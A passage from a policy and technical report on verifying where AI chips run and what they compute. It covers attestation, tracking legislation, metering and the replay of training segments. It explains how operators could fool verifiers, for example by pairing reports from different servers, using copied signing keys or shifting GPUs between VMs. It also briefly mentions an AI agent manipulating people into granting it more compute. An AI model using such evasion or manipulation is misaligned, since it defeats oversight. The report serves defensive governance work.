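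Petrie acknowledged that a firmware-only design cannot stop every physical attack. An attacker might tamper with the meter or disable the mechanism that halts the chip. He thought such attacks could require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. Firmware mistakes may be a more practical problem. If Nvidia signed a licensing version with an exploitable flaw, any chip whose counter still allowed that version could use it indefinitely.

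Petrie's design is least useful for chips that are already outside the vendor's reach. Petrie suggested that governments compel owners to update where they legally can. Elsewhere, owners who don't update could lose their warranties or the US government's "presumption of approval" for future purchases. People running smuggled H100s have no warranty to lose and aren't buying chips with US approval. Their chips have never received the new firmware, so the rollback counter does not block the old version.

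Petrie estimated in 2024 that a developer could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that deployment could begin within a year. Nvidia instead released software that monitors chips and lets the operator decide whether to run them.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia presented this software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program, or agent, on its servers. The agent collects data on each GPU's performance, temperature, faults and configuration, and sends it to a service Nvidia runs. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and has published its code. It offers the service free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs.

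For newer GPUs, the service also collects attestation reports, daily or on demand, and Nvidia's remote verification service checks them. The customer can include the results in a report for a third party, such as an auditor.

The location feature appears to use the delay method. TRT World reported in December 2025 that the software would use the chips' confidential-computing functions and time their communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell and was exploring support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

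Fleet Intelligence has turned out to monitor Hopper GPUs but not attest them, while it does both for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, a Hopper GPU, therefore gets monitoring without the signed report. Its operator controls the server that runs the monitoring agent and could alter the agent to report H100s that are no longer there.

This gap may exist because Fleet Intelligence attests machines that are not in confidential mode, which it supports only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, according to an unofficial copy of Nvidia's installation guide. The H100's silicon does not explain the gap, since Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the attestation process for one GPU as identical on Hopper and Blackwell. A regulator could still collect H100 reports through Nvidia's ordinary attestation tools, but it would have to arrange this with each operator and would need its own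 landmark servers to check location.

At first, customers could choose not to use Fleet Intelligence. For that reason, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to work as a serious anti-smuggling control. If an enrolled chip turned up in the wrong country, Nvidia might learn about it but could not use the software to disable it.

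In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited Bloomberg. Partners get Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status.

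On 30 November Nvidia announced a broader requirement. Some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify their chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The approvals for Humain and G42 alone allowed up to 70,000 chips, so 100,000 is a modest share of what Nvidia sells. It is unclear from the figure how many of the covered GPUs can attest, or how many are in places where smuggling is likely.

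In early December, Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start or exactly how audits would check location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no disclosed penalties or enforcement procedure. Nvidia can presumably refuse to sell more chips to a company that does not comply, which would be a serious threat to a growing cloud business but a weak one to a company that has already bought the chips it needs.

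### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a law that would require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster backed a matching bill in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill covered high-performance chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted or tampered with a chip.

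The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have one year from enactment, up from 180 days in the original bill, to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted".

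The mechanism can be separate from the chip, despite its name. The committee's definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, and the department would choose among them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, written declarations by companies, and "pings", in which the chip signals its location. Only pings would need anything like hardware attestation.

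Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would let an operator move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Petrie also recommended unannounced inspections. The department could still require them, because the committee's wording does not rule them out.

The duty applies when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so an H100 that is already abroad seems to fall outside it while it stays in the same data centre with the same owner. If the owner sold the chip after the rule took effect, the rule could then apply. The chip would need a mechanism that works on existing hardware, which might be no more than an inspection.

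The committee's text also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This is the industry's main objection, and under the committee's text it could become a legal argument about which techniques the department may require.

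Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, disputes this. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster has an interest in persuading colleagues that his bill will work, but his account fits the successful H100 demonstration and the delay-based feature that Nvidia had developed by December 2025. It is still fair to call these checks "untested" on large numbers of chips whose owners want to defeat them.

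Another objection, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, is that compulsory location checks could create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. This seems a more serious concern for licensing than for a basic delay check, because the delay check uses a signing function the chip already has, while a fault in a licensing system could halt a whole data centre.

Industry has also questioned whether the problem justifies the effort. According to Infobae, Nvidia said in October 2026 that authorities and the media had found only an "insignificant" diversion of controlled products. But a Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025.

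Pings appear to be cheap. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. The H100 demonstration used Google cloud servers, so a regulator might not need to build its own. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that pings were the cheapest of the bill's options. This comes from Infobae's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, which gives no figures. The conclusion is plausible because a server can check thousands of chips automatically, while inspectors have to travel to every site.

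The government's own costs would also be low. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated them at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money.

Lawmakers have also considered studying stronger measures. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the government assess possible chip security mechanisms, including their cost and ways to encourage industry to adopt them, and then recommend those that are technically feasible and cost-effective. Industry groups had asked for a similar feasibility review in July 2025, but they wanted it before Congress passed any requirement.

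The act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders had not released the final text, but people familiar with the negotiations said the act had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century.

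### Foster's proposal for an operating licence

The Chip Security Act would help the government find out where chips are, but would not stop them from working. According to Infobae, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would go further by introducing a bill in 2027 to require operating licences for advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before going online.

Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster planned a bill directing regulators to write rules both for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act addresses tracking but does not require a kill switch, which Nvidia publicly opposes and which worries Chinese authorities.

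Foster has not published a design, so it is unclear whether his licence would cover chips already in use. Nvidia could install the licensing system on new chips before shipping them. H100s would need something close to Petrie's firmware, which their owners would have to install. Congress could order Nvidia to write that firmware, and the Commerce Department could refuse new chips to owners who did not update their old ones. H100s that smugglers had already delivered would keep working without a licence.

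## What does attestation show about the algorithm a chip is running?

The GPU's own attestation report contains almost no evidence about the program the chip is running. Many proposed rules would treat training differently from inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. A rule might allow inference but restrict training, or allow only models that have passed a safety test. A verifier needs evidence about the program to enforce such a rule remotely. A location check or a clock-cycle licence works the same way for training and inference.

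### What the GPU's report leaves out

Intel (2026) publishes a sample attestation result for Blackwell GPUs. The result lists each GPU's hardware model, unique identifier, driver and VBIOS versions, and the outcome of Nvidia's usual checks. It does not identify any AI model, dataset or training program.

The GPU takes its measurements before the confidential virtual machine (VM) on the main processor sends it any work. The measurements therefore don't include the small programs the GPU runs, called kernels, or the data they process. An H100 could run inference in the morning and training in the afternoon, and all 64 of its measurement records would stay the same.

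*WarpGuard* (2026) works towards control-flow attestation for processors and GPUs together, which would record the path a program takes through its instructions. Nvidia's reports do not include this record.

### How the processor's report adds the program

The evidence about the program comes from the main processor, which measures the confidential VM as it starts. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe a service that rents out GPUs belonging to anonymous owners. The service cannot trust those owners, so it uses attestation to check each machine:

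1. The service prepares an encrypted disk for the machine and calculates which measurements a clean start should produce.
2. As the VM starts, the Intel processor records hashes of the VM's firmware, operating-system kernel and start-up program.
3. The start-up program sends the signed measurements to a key server. If they match the expected values, the server releases the key to the disk. Otherwise the disk stays encrypted and the VM stops.
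4. The running VM collects a signed report from its GPUs and copies it into a spare field in the processor's report. The processor then signs everything together.
5. The VM repeats the fourth step about every 72 minutes, using a new nonce each time.

Intel's standard service combines the evidence more loosely. A program in the VM collects one report from the processor and another from the GPU driver, then sends both to Intel. Intel checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia, and returns a signed result with a section for each. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, the number in a typical AI server. Intel also processes GPU reports alone, but warns that this is not a complete solution because the processor provides the measurements needed to trust the GPU.

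A verifier that uses this service depends on both companies. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no result. Intel offers a tool that can check GPU reports locally, but it still relies on Nvidia for reference values and certificate status.

### When the two reports come from different machines

An operator can mislead a verifier with genuine reports if nothing proves that they came from the same server. Suppose the operator runs approved inference software in a confidential VM on one server. On a second server, it runs unapproved training software on eight GPUs in confidential mode. It sends the verifier the processor's report from the first server and the GPU reports from the second. Every signature is valid, and the verifier wrongly concludes that the eight GPUs are running the approved software.

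A shared nonce would not prevent this, because the operator can pass the same nonce to both servers.

Patidar and colleagues put the GPU report inside the processor's report, which is a better defence. The approved VM on the first server would not include a report from a GPU it was not using. But the processor signs whatever the VM writes in the spare field, so the VM's software must check that the report came from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted connection. The verifier can trust that check only if it recognises the VM's measurements and nobody has copied the processor's signing key, as researchers did in 2025.

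Patidar and colleagues also tie each VM to the internet address from which it first passed attestation. This makes it harder, but not impossible, to copy the encrypted disk and start it elsewhere, because an internet address identifies a network connection rather than a machine.

### Why a hash is not an algorithm

Even if the two reports belong together, they show only which software the VM started with. Approved software can then load something else. An inference program reads a model from a file, and a general-purpose AI framework runs whatever script a user gives it. If the measurements leave out the model or the script, the operator can replace it without changing the hash.

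Measurements also have to cover settings, because a command-line option or an environment variable can change what a program does. Gloria Z points to an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, since an attacker can exploit them without breaking any cryptography.

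One remedy is for the measured software to include a small start-up program that checks the settings and the model before anything else runs. The private-AI company Tinfoil does this with a configuration file. The VM should also have no remote login, because an administrator could log in and start another program after the measurement.

If a hash covers a model's weights but not its architecture, two different models can have the same hash. If the software checks the file's hash before converting the file to another format, the check will not detect errors or deliberate changes introduced during the conversion.

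A complete set of hashes is useful only if someone knows what the software does. A reviewer has to read the source code and then confirm that it produces the exact program the chip measured. The most reliable way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Many builds are not reproducible because they include details that vary between machines. Gloria Z describes an alternative in which a trusted build service signs a statement linking the program to its source. But AI companies often keep their inference code secret and update it frequently, so a treaty body would need reviewers with access to that code and enough time to check each new version.

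Some companies already publish lists of approved software. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential inference service specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that the main model services from Google and Amazon did not offer customers attested inference, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document it. The hardware was ready, though, and *Beyond Training* estimated that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required attested inference.

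Reviewing the code doesn't show what the operator is using it for. Developers often improve a model by having it attempt many problems and then training it on the best attempts. A server producing those attempts runs the same inference code, with the same hashes, as a server answering customers, and the training can happen on another machine. An "inference only" rule would therefore allow much of the work that goes into training a new model.

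Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, deal with this by dividing the verifier's job in two. Attestation can help only with the first part, which confirms facts such as which model ran and how much computing it used. The second part decides whether the outcome was harmful, and the people affected can challenge that decision.

Showing that a developer used certain data is also easier than showing that it didn't use other data. Ansari suggests that a developer could prove to a regulator that it had kept a prohibited dataset out of training. The training software could record a hash of every file it read, but changing one character in a prohibited file would change its hash. To catch this, the approved software would have to compare the files' contents, perhaps inside the confidential VM so that the regulator never saw the data.

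### Work that never appears in a report

All of these checks concern computation that the operator has chosen to show. A GPU outside confidential mode provides no evidence about its program. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can collect firmware reports from Blackwell GPUs in ordinary mode, but those reports don't show what the GPUs are computing. If a regulator receives no report, the chip may be broken, idle or training a secret model.

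Operators can also hide work on machines that do report. The software that manages VMs could start a second confidential VM without the verifier's knowledge, and the approved VM could not detect it. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the host can move GPUs from one VM to another. The operator could therefore move a GPU to the second VM after one report and return it before the next. More frequent reports would make this less useful, because reassigning the GPU and loading another model take time.

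A small share of hidden work can matter. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the operator diverts 1% of that capacity, the hidden work takes about 116 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Real training would take longer because GPUs rarely run at full speed.

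*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that chips sign a certificate for each piece of work, recording the code and data behind each result. Because an operator could delete an incriminating certificate, the proposal also relies on permanent secure boot, which would restrict a chip to software that always produces the certificates. An H100 does not meet this requirement because it checks the signatures on its firmware but not on the programs that customers run.

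Large training runs are also difficult to verify because each server reports separately. A run on 8,000 GPUs needs 1,000 eight-GPU servers, each of which sends one report covering all eight GPUs. All 1,000 reports may show approved training software without showing whether the servers are training one large model or 1,000 small ones. Enforcing a limit on the total computing used to train a model requires knowing which. The approved software could record which other servers it exchanges data with. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also suggests using network switches to measure communication between chips, which follows recognisable patterns in large training runs.

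### A worked example: adding fine-tuning to an inference-only rule

Suppose a treaty at first allows only inference with approved models. The parties agree on a VM image, a file containing all the software the VM starts with. It includes an inference program and a start-up program that hashes each model file and loads it only if the hash is on a list signed by the treaty body. Nobody can log in to the VM remotely. The verifier accepts a combined report only if the VM image, the GPU's firmware and the driver all match its reference values.

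A year later, the treaty body decides to allow fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), up to 10<sup>21</sup> operations in total for each approved model. If an H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a server with eight of them would reach the limit in about 3.6 days.

The parties first need a new VM image with a training program and a way to count operations. They cannot rely on the GPU's usual profiling tools because, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, confidential mode disables kernel profiling and detailed event timing to keep them from leaking secrets. The image can instead estimate the total from the size of the job. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion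 parameters on 2 billion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, just under the limit. The verifier can check the estimate against the GPU's maximum speed and the time the job took.

The inference servers would reject the fine-tuned model because its hash is not on the approved list. To fix this, the training software could sign a record containing the new model's hash, the approved model it came from and the operations used so far. The inference software would then need an update to accept these records.

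The running total for a model has to carry over from one job to the next. Otherwise, a developer could fine-tune the model ten times in succession, using 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations each time, and reach nine times the treaty limit without any single job exceeding it. The treaty body should also keep its own copy of the total, because an operator could restore an old copy of the VM's disk and erase the latest jobs from the count.

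| Part of the scheme | What changes | Does a chip need a new key? |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's rule | It allows fine-tuning and accepts fine-tuned models with valid records | No |
| Reference values for the VM | The verifier adds the hashes of the new training and inference images | No |
| Software in the VM | Developers add the training program, the operation count and the signed records | No |
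| Key for signing the records | The training software creates one, and the processor's report vouches for it | No, because this is a software key |
| GPU driver and the firmware supplied with it | They change only if the training software needs a newer version, which would also need new reference values | No, although an H100 may derive a new attestation key from the new firmware |
| Processor firmware | Nothing | No |
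| Key the GPU uses to check firmware | Nothing | No |
| Secret identity keys in the GPU and processor | Nothing | No |

This change therefore needs no re-keying. In this example, the VM enforces the whole rule, but even if the treaty body wanted the GPU itself to refuse oversized training jobs, Nvidia could try to add that restriction through firmware signed with its existing key.

Some other rules would require new keys. If the treaty body wanted H100s to run only firmware that it had signed, the chips would need its public key, and they probably have no way to accept one. A rule that chips must sign with post-quantum algorithms would also require new keys. Both rules change whom or what the verifier trusts. A rule about which computations are allowed usually requires changes only to software and lists.

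But the new rule still depends on the old keys. An operator with a copied processor key could sign a report containing the new image's hash as easily as one containing the old image's. It could claim to have used 10<sup>20</sup> operations for fine-tuning when it had used 10<sup>25</sup> to train a new model. For this rule, the processor's key matters more than the GPU's because the evidence about the program comes from the processor.

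With a copied H100 identity key, an operator could make another device pose as the H100 and connect it to a genuine approved VM while the real H100 trained a model elsewhere. The verifier would count the H100 as busy with approved work.

The copied GPU key would not expire soon, either. In Intel's sample result, the certificates for the GPU's keys last until the end of the year 9999.

### Approving jobs before they start

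Attestation describes software that is already running. Some researchers have designed hardware that will not start a job without approval.

In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built such a system on an FPGA containing a small accelerator for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI models. Software normally runs a job by writing 12 values to the accelerator's control registers. These specify where to find the inputs and the model's weights, where to put the result, and how large the matrices are. The last value starts the job.

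In El-Hadedy's design, a separate circuit board approves jobs. It encrypts all 12 of a job's values together with a sequence number and sends them to a gate in front of the accelerator. The gate checks the whole job and confirms that its number is higher than any it has accepted. It writes the values to the accelerator only after both checks pass. While running a language model, the system released all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. The gate added about 10 microseconds to each job.

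Unless the gate checks the job as a whole, software could combine parts of different approved jobs into an unapproved one. In a simulation, a gate that checked each value separately ran such a combination in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts.

This is still far from approving an algorithm. The gate controls where the accelerator reads a model's weights from but not which weights are stored there, so an operator could put a different model in the approved location. A single pass through El-Hadedy's language model also takes 210 jobs, far too many for a regulator to review one by one. The design assumes that the operator's software cannot reset or reprogram the FPGA, and it does not cover physical attacks.

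Nobody could add this gate to an H100 already in a data centre, because the gate has to be the only route to the accelerator's control registers, and on a GPU those registers are inside the chip. An H100 checks signatures on some commands, but the confidential VM holds the key for them. The check therefore stops the host machine from altering the VM's commands but gives a regulator no control over them.

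A controller outside the GPU would be easier to add. El-Hadedy describes a system called ccAI that places one between the main processor and an unmodified accelerator. The controller checks all the traffic between them and slows the system by less than 6%. In principle, a regulator could require something similar in existing servers, but someone would have to install it in each one, and inspectors would need seals or regular visits to make sure the operator had not bypassed it.

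The easiest option for H100s already in use is to put the approval step in the confidential VM. Before starting a training job, the approved software could require a signed permit naming the model, the data and the maximum number of operations. This check would be weaker than a hardware gate, because an attacker who took over the VM's operating system could skip it. It also wouldn't stop anyone from using the GPU outside that VM.

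### Metering computation

A meter limits how much a chip computes rather than approving individual jobs. Petrie's firmware licence for the H100 would count clock cycles, so it would treat an hour of inference and an hour of training alike. To limit only fine-tuning, a regulator would also need evidence from the virtual machine about which program used the cycles.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests giving chips temporary licences and having them sign certificates that show how they used the licences. A regulator could refuse to renew a chip's licence if its certificates were missing or showed prohibited work. According to the paper, making chips tamper-proof enough for this is a major technical challenge.

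Chandra and colleagues propose a way to decide how large a computing budget should be. Their model covers a single AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. People who benefit from the agent contribute to keep it running, and people whom it harms contribute to stop it. The formula for each side's support, in which *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on are individual contributions, favours many small contributors over one large one:

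*S* = (√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + …)²

Five supporters who each contribute 4 units produce a score of 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 units produces a score of 36. If the difference between the scores is large enough, the agent receives a signed licence for a certain amount of computing. Greater support increases that amount, up to a ceiling set by safety evaluations.

The proposal is a mathematical model, and it assumes that chips can already enforce such licences. Chandra and colleagues exclude agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, because they consider a market inappropriate for those decisions. They regard manipulation as the main unsolved problem, since an agent might persuade people to support giving it a larger budget.

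For an H100 already in a data centre, these approaches differ mainly in what somebody would have to install:

| Approach | What it can limit | What an existing H100 would need |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and counting in a confidential VM | Models, data and estimated operations | New VM software |
| Clock-cycle licence | Total running time | New firmware from Nvidia, which the operator would have to install |
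| Controller between the processor and the GPU | Traffic to and from the GPU | New hardware in every server, with seals or inspections |
| Gate at the accelerator's control registers | Each job's memory locations, sizes and settings | A new chip |

### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

Any scheme that relies on a confidential VM has to keep the GPU in confidential mode, which slows some work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. Its authors work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they compared the same machine with confidential mode on and off and reported unfavorable results as well as favorable ones.

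| Work | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with standard software | 34–39% |
| Inference on one GPU, with modified software | Usually under 1% |
| Inference with a large model on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Inference with a large model on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs, with 16-bit numbers | Each step takes 11–13% longer |
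| Training on eight GPUs, with 8-bit numbers | Each step takes 24% longer |

In confidential mode, calculations run at almost the same speed, but encrypting communication causes delays. Each command from the main processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of generating text, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by sending many commands as a single package.

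Encrypting the links between GPUs also takes time, and better software cannot remove that delay. Training is slowed more because the GPUs exchange data constantly. Inference also slows when the answers are short. For one large model, the slowdown fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for 2,048 tokens.

Confidential mode therefore slows inference little enough that a regulator could reasonably require it. It slows training more. If the figures for one server also applied to a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the operator would lose roughly the work of 1,000. That loss would give the operator a commercial reason to resist the rule even if it had nothing to hide.

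The slowdown could be greater for a large cluster. Servers in a cluster normally use GPUDirect RDMA to send data straight from a GPU to the network. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processor and the encrypted connection at each end. In the tests, transfers between the processor and a GPU were about 15 to 19 times slower in confidential mode. The benchmark did not measure training across several servers, so it gives no figure for the large runs that regulators are most concerned about.

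A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, could remove the detour by letting GPUs and network cards exchange data securely inside the protected system. Both devices and their drivers have to support it, and that support was not yet available for the server in the tests.

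## How can chips without a trustworthy key be checked?

A verifier cannot always trust a chip's signatures, because somebody may have copied the key or the chip may be too old to attest properly. In those cases, the verifier can repeat some of the chip's work, monitor its power use and network traffic, or send inspectors. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how many such chips exist and how long they will stay in use.

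### How large is the old stock?

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company revenues and prices. Its quarterly estimates for Nvidia's main AI chips add up to these totals:

| Nvidia chips | Sold from 2022 to October 2025 | Combined speed in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | 0.9 million | 0.3 million |
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 4.3 million | 4.3 million |
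| H20 (a slower Hopper chip for China) | 1.5 million | 0.2 million |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 2.5 million | 6.4 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by comparing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. One Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the combined speed of all AI chips sold by early 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The 4.3 million H100s and H200s therefore made up less than 29% of the total, and their share is falling quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian news report on the same estimates, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), puts Blackwell's share at about half by mid-2026.

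Growth of 2.6 times a year means that total capacity doubles about every 8.7 months. If the old chips all stay in service and nobody makes more of them, their share of the total after a time *t* is:

share(*t*) = share(0) × 2<sup>−*t*/*D*</sup>

Here *D* is the doubling time of total capacity. The share of H100s and H200s would fall from 29% in early 2026 to 11% after one year, 4% after two and less than 2% after three. If capacity doubled only every 18 months, the share after three years would be about 7%.

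For chips that cannot be re-keyed, the formula applies only after vendors stop selling them. Nvidia has not documented whether Blackwell's identity key can be replaced. If it cannot, the number of chips with permanent keys is still growing.

A small share of the total can still be a lot of computing. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose an operator has 10,000 of them and achieves 40% of that speed. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take:

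10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 290 days

That run uses ten times the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The same 10,000 chips could finish a run at the EU's threshold in 29 days. They are only about one in every 430 H100s and H200s sold, and they can do the same work in 2029 as in 2026, even if many faster chips exist by then.

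Chips without a trustworthy key remain a concern until they wear out or their owners scrap them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a likely service life of three to six years. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024, so most of those would go out of service between 2027 and 2030, though an operator with a secret project might keep them longer. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that large commercial developers used earlier generations to train leading models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still used mainly Hopper chips.

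A verifier therefore needs a way to check these chips for perhaps five more years.

### Repeating parts of a training run

If a developer saves enough records during training, a verifier can repeat part of the run on its own computers and see whether it gets the same result. This requires no signature from the chips that did the original work.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for regulators. Chips would occasionally store a hash of the model weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a full training record. Inspectors would read the hashes from a sample of chips and check that the developer's records accounted for them. The hashes usefully link the training to particular chips, but the link depends on firmware that stores them correctly.

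Other methods use only the developer's records. *SciCheck* (2026) describes one for scientists who want to check each other's results, and a regulator could use much the same procedure:

1. The developer divides the run into segments, each with a fixed number of training steps. For each segment, it saves the model's full state at the start, a list of the data used, and the weights at the end.
2. After each pass through the training data, the developer combines the hashes of these records into a single hash and publishes it on a public ledger. Anyone can later detect a change to a record.
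3. The verifier chooses segments at random, using a number that did not exist when the developer published the hash. The developer therefore cannot know in advance which segments to fake carefully.
4. The developer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest to save space.
5. The verifier loads the starting state of each chosen segment, repeats the steps with the same data, and compares its final weights with the recorded ones.

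The verifier must check more segments to catch smaller amounts of cheating. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, the chance that *k* random checks miss all of them is about (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 1% false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, the same 300 checks have a 3% chance. Sampling is therefore likely to miss a brief use of prohibited data, though it works well for exposing a training run that is largely invented.

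The checks also take computing power. If the developer divided the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run into 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them would take 3% of the original computing. A verifier with 1,000 trustworthy H100s would need 87 days. Dividing the run into 100,000 segments would reduce this to about nine days, but the developer would have to save ten times as many records. One full saved state of a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 840 gigabytes if each parameter needs 12 bytes.

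*SciCheck* limits storage by letting the developer delete most records after each pass through the data. Developers of large language models often make only about one pass, so a regulator would have to choose segments to check more often. If it chose 100 times during a run of 10,000 segments, the developer would need to store about 100 new states at a time, or 84 terabytes. A company with 10,000 GPUs could easily afford that much storage.

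A harder problem is that an honest repeat rarely gives the same numbers. GPUs may add a long list of numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then produces slightly different totals. *OVIG* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is difficult with the optimised software developers use for training, so it compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and accepts differences up to a limit based on experiments. *SciCheck* compares the error in the final weights with the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved by 10 units and the repeat ended 0.1 units from the recorded result, the error would be 1%.

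Any such tolerance leaves some room for cheating. A regulator would have to test how much a developer could change without exceeding the tolerance, using the same kinds of chips and software as the original run.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the verifier needs the weights and the training data for the chosen segments, which are among a developer's most valuable assets. The developer might accept a check on computers in a sealed room that both sides had inspected. A cryptographic proof could show that the calculations were correct without revealing the weights or data, but *OVIG* describes such proofs as still too costly and difficult for routine training of large models. Testing the finished model is cheaper, but *OVIG* notes that this does not show that the developer followed the declared training process.

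Successful repetition is unusually strong evidence about the algorithm, because the verifier has run the actual training code. It does not show which chips did the original work or what else those chips did. A developer could provide perfect records of one run while training a second model elsewhere.

### Accounting for all the chips' time

To deal with that second model, a verifier can ask the operator to account for all of its computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips were used for, and the verifier checks the declarations by rerunning samples of the work or classifying it. The verifier then adds up the confirmed work and compares the total with what the chips could have done. If the difference is too small for a prohibited training run, the operator has shown that no such run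 took place on those chips. The paper rates the method's feasibility as medium and estimates that it would take less than a year to develop.

The accounts have to be very accurate. An operator with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed can perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the verifier must account for more than 99% of the total.

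Ordinary engineering choices can cause much larger errors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of recomputation, in which chips save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. A developer using it might declare a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

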